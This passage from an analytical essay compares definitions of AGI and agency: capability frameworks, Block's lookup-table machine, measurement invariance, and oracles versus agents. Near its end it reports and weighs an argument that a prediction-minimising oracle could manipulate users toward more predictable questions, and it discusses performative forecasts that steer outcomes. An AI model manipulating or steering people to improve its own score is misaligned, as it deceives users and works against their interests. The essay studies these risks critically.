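| Memoryless predictor | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column matches most people's intuitions about the two predictors, but only because Hendrycks and colleagues made memory storage one of the ten abilities and the pointer a small part of another. If they had combined storage with retrieval, an amnesiac system that recalled its training perfectly would have scored 50% for memory instead of zero. Using a geometric mean therefore still requires a judgment about which abilities are essential. Setting a minimum score for each one would make that judgment explicit.

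### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 avoids the problem of a total score by reporting a separate result for each of ten faculties instead. They drew the list from experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as from mental testing, and it includes faculties that Hendrycks and colleagues don't score separately, such as attention and social understanding. They left speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they recommend measuring it too.

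The last column below shows what each faculty might require that an answer-only system with memory would lack.

| Faculty | What it covers | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text | None |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, actions and internal thoughts | Controlling a body, a computer or tools |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and noticing changes | Noticing anything between questions |
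| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Learning from the results of its own actions |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Remembering to act at a certain time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | None |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and adjusting its own thinking | Very little |
| Executive functions | Setting goals, planning and resisting habits | Setting goals without being asked |
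| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular domains | Carrying out a plan |
| Social cognition | Interpreting and responding to other people | Very little |

The comparison with people has three stages. Examiners first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, some easy for people and others hard. The tasks should be private, so the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent organization should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults who have finished at least secondary school, which is a lower standard than that of the well-educated adult. Finally, the examiners work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

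Burnell and colleagues do not set a threshold for AGI. They say that a system below the median person on any faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample. The second statement is true of each faculty separately, but the half may be made up of different people each time. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a system just above the median on all of them would match only about one person in 1,024 on every faculty, and only about one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Both figures should be much higher in practice because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others (the positive manifold), but most people would still fall below the median on at least one.

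No real system has a profile yet. The paper's three profiles are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Goals, self-knowledge and reminders

Executive functions sound like the faculty most likely to exclude an oracle, because Burnell and colleagues define them as abilities that make goal-directed behavior possible. They list six: setting and maintaining goals, planning, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, resolving conflicts between goals or responses, and working memory. Examiners can test five of these with questions. For example, a system shows inhibitory control when it correctly answers a puzzle that closely resembles a famous one with a different answer.

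Setting goals is harder to classify. A predictor working on a long proof may decide to prove a smaller result first and return to the main one later, which is, in a modest sense, setting and maintaining a goal. But it would not decide by itself that the proof was worth attempting. The framework describes goals as a way "to organize and direct action" but doesn't specify whether the first goal has to come from the system, so an oracle can pass if a goal from the examiner is enough.

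Metacognition requires even less independence. It includes knowing one's own limits, judging how likely an answer is to be correct, and noticing mistakes. An examiner can test all of these by asking "how sure are you?" and checking the answers. Choosing how to learn, such as moving on from familiar material to something else, is the part closest to self-direction, but an oracle could do that by asking its user for different examples. The memoryless predictor could judge its confidence well but couldn't track what it had learned from one question to the next.

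An oracle risks more on generation, the faculty that covers producing actions, including mouse movements and the control of a robot, but not choosing them. Under the other definition, an oracle lost only one point in a hundred for being unable to use a pointer, but it could lose much more when ranked against people. Suppose that action tasks make up a fifth of the generation score, and that nearly everyone scores between 90 and 98 because nearly everyone can speak, write and use a mouse. An oracle that is perfect at everything except action would score 80 and rank below almost the entire sample. Burnell and colleagues do not specify how to combine tasks, so the size of this penalty is unknown.

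Memory poses a similar problem because it includes both general knowledge, at which all four test cases excel, and memory of particular events. If examiners averaged the two, the memoryless predictor's expert knowledge could hide its inability to remember events, and the dispute over averages would arise again within a single faculty.

Memory also includes prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when the moment comes. Hendrycks and colleagues do not test it. Burnell and colleagues give the example of remembering to get milk at the store. The trained predictor can do this if the user's next message says "I'm at the store", but not if the cue is a time of day, as with the cake in the oven. This comes closer than anything else in the framework to requiring a system to start something by itself, and the predictor in a loop could do it if its program included a clock.

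Burnell and colleagues treat a system's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks, separately from its abilities. A cognitive profile therefore records whether a system can maintain a goal or plan a series of actions, but not whether it is inclined to pursue goals of its own. If examiners tested the restricted agent with its ban in force, it could have the same profile as the trained predictor, even if the agent wanted to act and the predictor wanted nothing.

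## How closely a machine must resemble a human mind

A cognitive profile shows how well a system performs on each ability, but not how it produces its answers. A machine can resemble a person in its results, its set of abilities, or its inner workings. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild can both answer 56 to seven times eight, but the child can also tell a story. They also reach the answer differently, because the child remembers it from school and the calculator works it out in binary.

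Definitions based on tasks and jobs require only that a machine match human results, because the value of the work doesn't depend on how the worker thinks. Hendrycks and colleagues also require the machine to have the same set of abilities as a human. They worry that a system might succeed at broad tasks through "compensatory strategies", using a strength to cover for an ability it lacks.

The demand for similar inner workings comes mostly from researchers who want AI to explain the human mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) compares most current AI to an airplane, which flies but doesn't explain how birds do. Its main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers retrained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers consider it a candidate for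 a unified theory of cognition. But when Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models only a description of one standard decision task, some predicted people's choices about as well. They conclude that Centaur's good predictions don't show that it works the way people do.

This objection is strong against Centaur as a theory of psychology but weak against calling a machine intelligent, since an airplane flies even though it doesn't fly the way a bird does. Perfect resemblance would also be an impossible standard, as in the old joke by two scientists, quoted by Da Pelo and colleagues, that the best model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat".

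### The case that results are enough

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) makes the classic argument for judging a machine by its results. In Turing's imitation game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and has to work out which is which. Turing puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the questioner will be wrong as often. Typing keeps appearance and voice out of the game, which Turing thought drew "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities.

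Turing saw that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thinks in a way "very different from what a man does." He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine wins. Winning therefore counts as evidence of thought, but a machine that loses may still be able to think.

Philosophers later added an argument about hardware, called multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who pointed out in 1967 that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly. If different physical states can all be pain, pain can't be identical to any one of them. Many philosophers concluded that a state is pain because of its causes and effects, a view called functionalism. If intelligence also depends only on causes and effects, being made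 of silicon doesn't prevent a machine from having it.

David Lewis replied that pain might be one physical state in people and another in mollusks, just as the winning lottery number can be 03 one week and 61 the next. His reply weakens Putnam's argument against identifying pain with brain states, but it still allows for intelligent machines, which could have a physical state of their own.

However, multiple realizability shows at most that the material doesn't matter, and leaves open whether the organization does. For a functionalist, pain must cause other mental states, such as the belief that one is in pain, as well as behavior such as crying out. Two systems could behave identically and still differ in how their internal states affect one another, so the argument doesn't show that producing the same results is enough.

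### Block's machine

The best-known argument that organization does matter comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It describes a machine that holds a perfect conversation by looking up stored replies:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, and they have a finite number of words to choose from. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore enormous but finite.
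2. In some of these conversations, one party's replies are all sensible. A large team with enough time could in principle list every conversation of this kind.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the questioner's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.
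4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything that anyone types during the hour.
5. It has no intelligence of its own, because its programmers thought of every joke and argument in advance. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to give sensible replies is not sufficient for intelligence. How a system produces them matters too.

Block supports the fifth step with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's play looks brilliant, but once someone discovers the method, it no longer counts as evidence of Jones's intelligence.

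Block does not require an intelligent machine to work as people do. He writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms. His argument rules out only one way of producing answers.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the fifth step. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, a program could convert it into a table, much as programmers speed up software by calculating results in advance, and nobody would have to write any replies. McDermott argues that if the model was intelligent, we can't simply assume that the table isn't. One could object that the thinking took place while the computer was filling in the table. But that objection also depends on how the table was made, and looking at its replies would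 not settle the matter.

### A table too big to build

The usual objection to Block is that no such table could exist. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, considers how much information physics allows a machine to store and retrieve in time. According to Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a memorizing machine could pass only a test lasting no more than a few seconds.

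Any real machine that converses well for an hour must therefore do something more efficient than look up whole conversations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that to explain how a compact program could do so well, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He finds this idea extremely interesting, but is reluctant to conclude that efficiency determines whether something has a mind.

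Block replies that his argument is about what "intelligence" means, so the machine only has to be logically possible, and it doesn't matter whether anyone could build it. He adds that anyone who requires efficiency has already accepted his conclusion, because efficiency is a fact about how a system works inside.

Both replies refute a definition of intelligence as good conversation, but they are much weaker objections to using conversation as evidence of intelligence. If the only machines that could converse well without intelligence in this way cannot exist, a long and varied conversation is still a good reason to think that a real system is intelligent.

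The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks language models have removed even this reassurance, because they show that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers and still be quite small. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. A glance is usually enough to recognize fruit in a grocery store, but not if we know that people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, if we know that engineers built a machine to produce human-sounding text, we have reason to test it harder than we would test a person.

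Memory affects how hard the test can be. A table would need an entry for every possible conversation to imitate the trained predictor, which remembers what came before, but only one entry per question to imitate the memoryless predictor. By Block's figures, the memoryless predictor's table would need 10^15 entries for questions of 20 words. At 100 bytes per reply, a large data center could store the 100 petabytes required, but a million people each writing one reply a minute would need about 1,900 years to produce them. A quiz of short, unconnected questions is therefore much weaker evidence of intelligence than a conversation in which each reply must fit all the earlier ones.

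### Whether human tests work on machines

Even an honestly obtained score can mislead if a test doesn't measure the same thing in machines as in people. Psychologists call the property they need measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that a test has this property when it measures the same thing in different groups.

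Suppose that a person and a machine both score 70 on a reasoning test. People get 10 points from easy items that everyone passes, plus 0.8 points for each unit of reasoning ability, so the person's ability is 75. The machine has seen many similar puzzles in training, so it gets 60 points from familiarity and only 0.2 points for each unit of ability, which puts its ability at 50. Their equal scores therefore reflect different abilities. A weaker form of invariance requires only that the number of points per unit of ability be the same for both groups. A given score gap between two machines would then reflect the same difference in ability as that gap between two people, but a machine's score still could not be compared with a person's.

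Personality and attitude tests designed for people often fail to transfer to language models. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Meyer and colleagues compared 56 language models with people on 29 questionnaires. People who agree with a statement such as "I enjoy parties" tend to disagree with its opposite, so their scores on the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82). A model that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other, so the models' scores were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81). Habits of answering a certain way regardless of content explained 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' responses, but only 9% to 16% in people's.

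A model can also answer a psychological test consistently without the test measuring what it should. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models passed a standard check of consistency on a personality test, but their answers did not group into the five traits that the test finds in people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behavior in realistic tasks, and sometimes indicated the opposite.

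These results are only indirect evidence about tests of ability, because agreeing with everything distorts a personality score but doesn't help a model solve an equation. They do show that researchers have to check whether a human test works on a machine, and what a score like GPT-5's 57% on the ten-ability test means depends on the answer.

A poor fit doesn't prove that the machine lacks the ability, either. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that the method may be at fault, and suggests disabling parts of a model to find out which mechanisms contribute to a response. Not all researchers accept strict invariance as a requirement. *GYROval* points out that a well-known index of human values lacks it across countries.

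### Notes, long contexts and search tools

The difference between equal results and equal abilities matters most for memory. A language model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. If a model has no lasting memory, a developer can give it a very long context and put all its earlier conversations there. A search tool can similarly make up for facts the model doesn't know or can't reliably recall. Critics call these workarounds because they improve the results without giving the model the missing ability.

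The workaround can require more processing as the record grows. If the owner of the washing machine exchanges 1,000 words a day with an oracle, the record after a year is 365,000 words long, and the model may have to process all of it to answer a question about the filter. A person who has learned about the filter can answer without rereading the record.

One reply is that people use notes and search engines too. Turing did not sharply distinguish a notebook from memory. He compared a computer's store to the paper a human clerk uses for calculations, and said that part of the store corresponds to the clerk's memory when the clerk works without paper. Aaronson asks why a person may legitimately use pencil and paper but not a computer.

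The reply is convincing for facts, but less so for skills. A surgeon may look up a dosage, but nobody would trust one who had to read how to tie a knot before every stitch. Even someone who relies on notes has to remember that they exist and what they are for. The trained predictor could remember this itself, but the memoryless predictor would need someone to supply the right notes each time.

Whether a workaround is fair therefore depends on the purpose of the test. A test of whether the system can do a job should allow any tool that a human worker could use and include the cost of using it, but testers should take the tools away, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, to find out whether the model itself can remember.

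### Which humans set the standard

Which humans a machine is compared with matters as much as how it must resemble them. Legg's Minimal AGI and the definition by Genewein and colleagues use typical adults as the standard, while Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. The higher levels in Morris and colleagues' scheme require a machine to match at least the top tenth of skilled adults.

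Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of whether a system that had learned only what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Some of the evidence was already available, including an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. An oracle could in principle pass, since it could give the theory as an answer. But almost no human could, so failing would not show that a system lacks the intelligence of an ordinary person. A system that passed might still lack breadth and be unable, for example, to follow the plot of a film.

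The following system has an imaginary jagged profile, with some abilities much stronger than others. All the scores are out of 100.

| Ability | System | Median adult | Well-educated adult | Top tenth at this ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98 | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| Writing | 92 | 50 | 75 | 88 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 65 | 60 | 68 | 85 |
| Remembering last week's conversations | 62 | 60 | 64 | 80 |

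The system beats the median adult at everything, so it counts as an AGI by that standard. If it has to match a well-educated adult in every ability, it fails, because it falls slightly short on games and memory. If only the average matters, it passes that standard easily, scoring about 79 against 69. It fails the expert standard either way, because experts average about 86 (last column), although it is better than most experts at mathematics and writing.

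The last column also describes hardly anyone, because few people are in the top tenth for all four abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid such a standard. They want to measure what educated individuals can often do, not a "superhuman aggregate" of everything educated people collectively know.

### Whether humans should be the standard at all

Goldfeder and colleagues, whose February 2026 paper proposes replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", think all of these standards start from a mistake. Evolution made people good at what helped them survive, and people then defined "general" as whatever they are good at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but a programmer can now write a much stronger chess program without great difficulty. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. People also can't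 perceive many of the things they can't do, so their abilities seem more general than they are.

Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three, and so can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it is also true of any machine. If limited resources rule out generality, then nothing is general, and we can't use the word to distinguish a person from a chess program.

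They also argue that aiming at every computable task is not feasible, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem that no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem treats all possible problems as equally important. The argument is weaker against Legg and Hutter's definition, which gives simple environments more weight and does not require a system to be best in each one.

The proposed replacement is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do, and can also do things humans cannot. This definition would count a talent such as echolocation, which a purely human standard leaves out. It is less human-centered than its rivals, but human ability is still the level to beat, and someone still has to decide what is important.

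The defense of human standards is mostly practical. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". Examiners can give people and machines the same test and compare the results, which they can't do with an imaginary mind of unlimited generality. This defense requires only that human breadth, even if limited, be enough to count as general, so that a machine with the same breadth would count too. It doesn't show how to rank machines that have passed the human level.

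### The claim that AGI is already here

Whether someone thinks AGI has arrived depends largely on how closely they think a machine must resemble a human mind. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Agüera y Arcas counts even the first language models as general because of their breadth.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more demanding case in Nature in early 2026. They begin with a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California, they arrange the evidence in three tiers:

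- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.
- The expert tier covers gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries.

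They argue that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we would never require a person to reach the third. A general intelligence does not have to be perfect, master every subject or be built like a brain. People have false memories and biases, so a machine's errors don't disqualify it. They also reject Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year.

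The argument depends on treating machines like people, whose intelligence we infer from what they say and do. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) rejects this comparison, arguing that we know the mechanism that generates a language model's text and that it explains the model's behavior without appealing to understanding. But a complete account of the neurons in a person's brain might also explain that person's behavior without referring to understanding, and we wouldn't conclude that the person understood nothing. Bergen also told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged. Engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing how it solves a problem.

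In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that success on benchmarks, even many of them, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. In support, Marcus cites an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The general point is sound, since tests can leave out important abilities and models can train on similar questions. The productivity estimate is weaker support because it also depends on adoption.

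Chen and colleagues make a good case that current models are intelligent in a broad sense, but they do not show that the models meet every definition of AGI. A system can reach the expert tier and still score zero for long-term memory, as GPT-5 did on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Bodies and senses

Most of the definitions do not require a body. Turing did not want to penalize a machine for failing to "shine in beauty competitions", just as he would not penalize a man for losing a race against an airplane. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

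The test does require sight and hearing, however, which are worth ten points each out of a hundred. A blind mathematician would lose at least ten points despite clearly having general intelligence. Requiring particular senses makes the test a worse measure of intelligence, because the score then depends more on how closely a system resembles a typical person.

Chen and colleagues point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated for years almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They say people would also call a bodiless alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that requiring machines to have a body is human-centered bias. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, notes that their definition is also human-centered, since it refers to the cognitive tasks humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien would be intelligent but would lack an ability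 the definition covers.

The best-known test that requires a body is the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Goldfeder and colleagues take it as a reminder that language alone isn't enough and that people adapt well to new surroundings. But the test combines the intelligence needed to work out where a stranger keeps the filters with the physical ability to lift the pot. An oracle that could see the kitchen through a visitor's phone might direct the visitor through the whole job.

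Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, gives a better reason for caring about bodies. He argues that a general intelligence must be able to adapt to feedback from its surroundings. Hawking's case doesn't answer this argument, because he had a body and had lived an active life before his illness. But a system can get feedback without a body. If the oracle's first suggestion fails, the owner can report that there is still water in the drum, and the trained predictor can revise its diagnosis.

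## What makes a system an agent

Responding to feedback is one of several meanings of agency. *Defining AI Agents* reports that computer scientists have used "agent" inconsistently since the 1970s, and that leading companies still disagree. OpenAI's definition covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. Four broader definitions, ordered roughly from loosest to strictest, differ on whether oracles are agents.

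### Anything that senses and acts

In a 1995 textbook that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. A thermostat qualifies because it reads the temperature and switches a heater on or off. A chess engine, which reads a position and returns a move, and a chatbot, which reads text and writes more text, also qualify.

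All four test cases qualify too, so this definition doesn't distinguish an oracle from a robot. Its advantage is that it allows one theory to cover every kind of system, and Legg and Hutter use it for that purpose.

### Systems that a goal explains

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can predict some things best by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating them as if they had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. Nobody needs this stance for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why it falls in a parabola and a desire to reach the ground would not.

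Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule that gives an output for each input, or as an agent, by a goal that it pursues more or less well. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent) = G ÷ (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behavior if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals. D is the probability of the same behavior if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

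They tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and what is in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons but sometimes makes a wrong move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the formula favored the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the formula favored the agent description by about 940 to one. The formula also favored the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a device was unlikely to get there at all.

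A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent because describing its goal, "keep the room near the chosen temperature", is about as simple as describing its mechanism, "heat when the room is too cold". One of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo is a clearer case. It chooses moves without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A chess engine is an agent for the same reason.

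An oracle probably counts as an agent as well, since "it tries to answer correctly" is a much shorter description of its behavior than a list of all its answers. But this depends on what information the observer already has. An observer who has an encyclopedia can describe the oracle just as briefly without referring to a goal, as in "it prints what the encyclopedia says". Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition relative.

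### Systems that would respond to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to fit perfectly in a pipe to argue that a test of agency shouldn't look only at what a system actually does. The rock blocks the water as well as if it were trying to, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

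Their main example is a mouse that can step left or right on ice. It moves the way it intended 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. Aiming right gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, and aiming left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns this, it will aim left. It will also aim left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice starts to reverse most of its steps.

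A further experiment makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.

The thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reward the same way, because the finished system no longer learns. A chess engine that searches through future moves does better, because it will play differently as soon as someone changes the rules in its program.

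A chatbot may also adapt without further training, because people can tell it what has changed. Suppose an oracle has concluded that a washing machine's filter is blocked. The owner tells it that a stubborn brother will do the repair, and that he checks the pump when told to check the filter, and vice versa. The owner then asks which part is blocked. A system that only reports its conclusions will still name the filter, but one that is trying to get the machine working will name the pump so that the brother checks the filter.

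The trained predictor should give the first answer if its training worked as intended. The restricted agent might give the second. The predictor in a loop adapts to the results of its actions because the program feeds them back to it. If a button on the repairer's website starts to cancel appointments instead of confirming them, the system will detect the cancellation and try something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of loop as a way to turn a non-agentic system into an agent.

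### Systems with goals of their own

The strictest definition requires a system to set its own goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a 1997 definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, in which an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Some philosophers describe an even higher kind of agency, the ability to reflect on one's own desires. For example, a dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can ask why they eat when stressed and decide to stop.

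Thermostats and chess engines don't set their own goals. A chatbot may choose intermediate goals, but its main task usually comes from the user. The predictor in a loop is similar if someone gives it a task. If nobody has specified a goal and the program only prompts it with "what next?", any goal has to come from the predictor's own replies.

This standard is probably too strict as a general definition of agency. An employee who works all day toward an employer's goals is still an agent, and people didn't choose their most basic desires either. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency in machines than other fields set for people.

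| System | Senses and acts | A goal explains it | Responds to different consequences | Sets its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Borderline | No | No |
| Chess engine that searches | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot | Yes | Probably | Depends on its training | Usually not |
| Restricted agent | Yes | Yes | Probably, through its answers | Possibly |
| Trained predictor | Yes | Probably | No, if it only reports its conclusions | No |
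| Memoryless predictor | Yes | Probably | No, if it only reports its conclusions | No |
| Predictor in a loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody gives it a task |

### The profile of an oracle

Agency can also be a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues say it depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances (the range of actions open to it). Their example of having no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. Many people with the condition can communicate by blinking, though, which puts them in much the same position as an oracle.

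Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, each with a scale from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction.
- Efficacy is how much a system can change its environment, adjusted for how much that environment matters to people.
- Goal complexity runs from one simple goal, through many subgoals that the system must balance, to goals that it generates itself.
- Generality is the range of tasks that it can do.

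The first four rows below are their ratings. The last is an estimate for an oracle with expert knowledge of every subject.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Expert oracle | 2 | 2 to 4 | 4, or 0 if it has no goals | 4 |

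The oracle is the most general system in the table, though it is less autonomous than a program that only plays Go. Its efficacy could still be high. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where a system can affect the world only through people. A system with complete control over a mediated environment gets a 4 for efficacy, as the driverless car does. An oracle whose advice a government always followed might reach that level, while one that helped people with washing machines would get a 2.

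Goal complexity is harder to rate because the scale combines the ability to handle complicated requests with the pursuit of goals. ChatGPT-3.5 got a 3 for responding sensibly to complicated requests, and by that standard an expert oracle deserves at least a 4. But a system that pursues no goal gets a 0, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it isn't an agent. The trained predictor can work out a complicated plan for someone else without pursuing the plan's goal, so either rating is defensible.

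### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The best-known division of advanced AI systems comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and its first type is the oracle. A genie carries out a command, and Arbital, an online reference work, equates it with a system that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user. SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of the book describes sovereigns as autonomous agents. In the example of the broken washing machine, a genie would book a repairer when told to and then wait for the next command, while a sovereign might run the whole household without further instructions.

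Bostrom's fourth type, the tool, is classified on a different basis. The EA Forum defines tool AI as AI that resembles a tool rather than an agent, while "oracle" describes only a system's output, so one system can be both. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the chapter, an oracle could be a tool or "a rational agent constrained to only act through answering questions".

The trained predictor and the memoryless predictor are therefore both oracles and tools, if they pursue no goals. The restricted agent is only an oracle, and a program that guides a lathe through a fixed series of cuts is only a tool. The predictor in a loop is neither, and would be a genie or a sovereign depending on how broad its task was.

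Bostrom warned that a tool powerful enough to search for solutions might start to behave like an agent without anyone having planned it.

### A system whose actions are texts

Genewein and colleagues ask whether AGI has to be "agentic" and answer that high-level cognitive ability could in theory exist without agency. Their example is oracles, which "do not pursue goals of their own". But they also describe a question-answering system in a persistent world as an agent that acts through text, with less control over the world and fewer ways to act on it than other agents.

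In a persistent world, the effects of an answer last and can influence later questions. For example, when a system gives advice about a washing machine, the owner's next question depends on what happened when they followed it. A written exam lacks this persistence, because the second question is the same whatever the candidate wrote for the first. A system can act in a persistent world without a memory of its own, as the memoryless predictor does, because the owner and the washing machine retain the effects of its answers.

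The two statements use different senses of "agent", so they need not conflict. A question-answering system can meet the loosest definition by acting through text without meeting the strictest, which requires it to have goals of its own. The second statement alone doesn't show that such a system has goals.

Genewein and colleagues also claim that even an oracle whose only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. For example, an oracle that diagnosed washing machines could reduce its errors by persuading owners to buy simpler models.

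This argument is sound for a system that chooses its answers to reduce its total future error. It is weaker for one that tries only to get the current answer right, because easier questions later wouldn't improve its current score. It is weaker still for a predictor that learned entirely from existing text, since its predictions could not change that text and its training never rewarded it for steering anyone. Even when steering would improve a system's score, the system may not have learned to steer.

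### Forecasts that change the outcome

A system that concentrates on the current question can still have an incentive to influence events, because its answer can affect the event it is about. Researchers call this performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that influences the result. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers to another road.

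Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail this year. If the figure is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it has a 10% chance of failing. If the figure is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 99%.

The oracle's score is the square of the difference between its forecast and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. If it forecasts a 10% chance of failure and failure occurs 10% of the time, its average score is (0.1 × 0.9²) + (0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.09.

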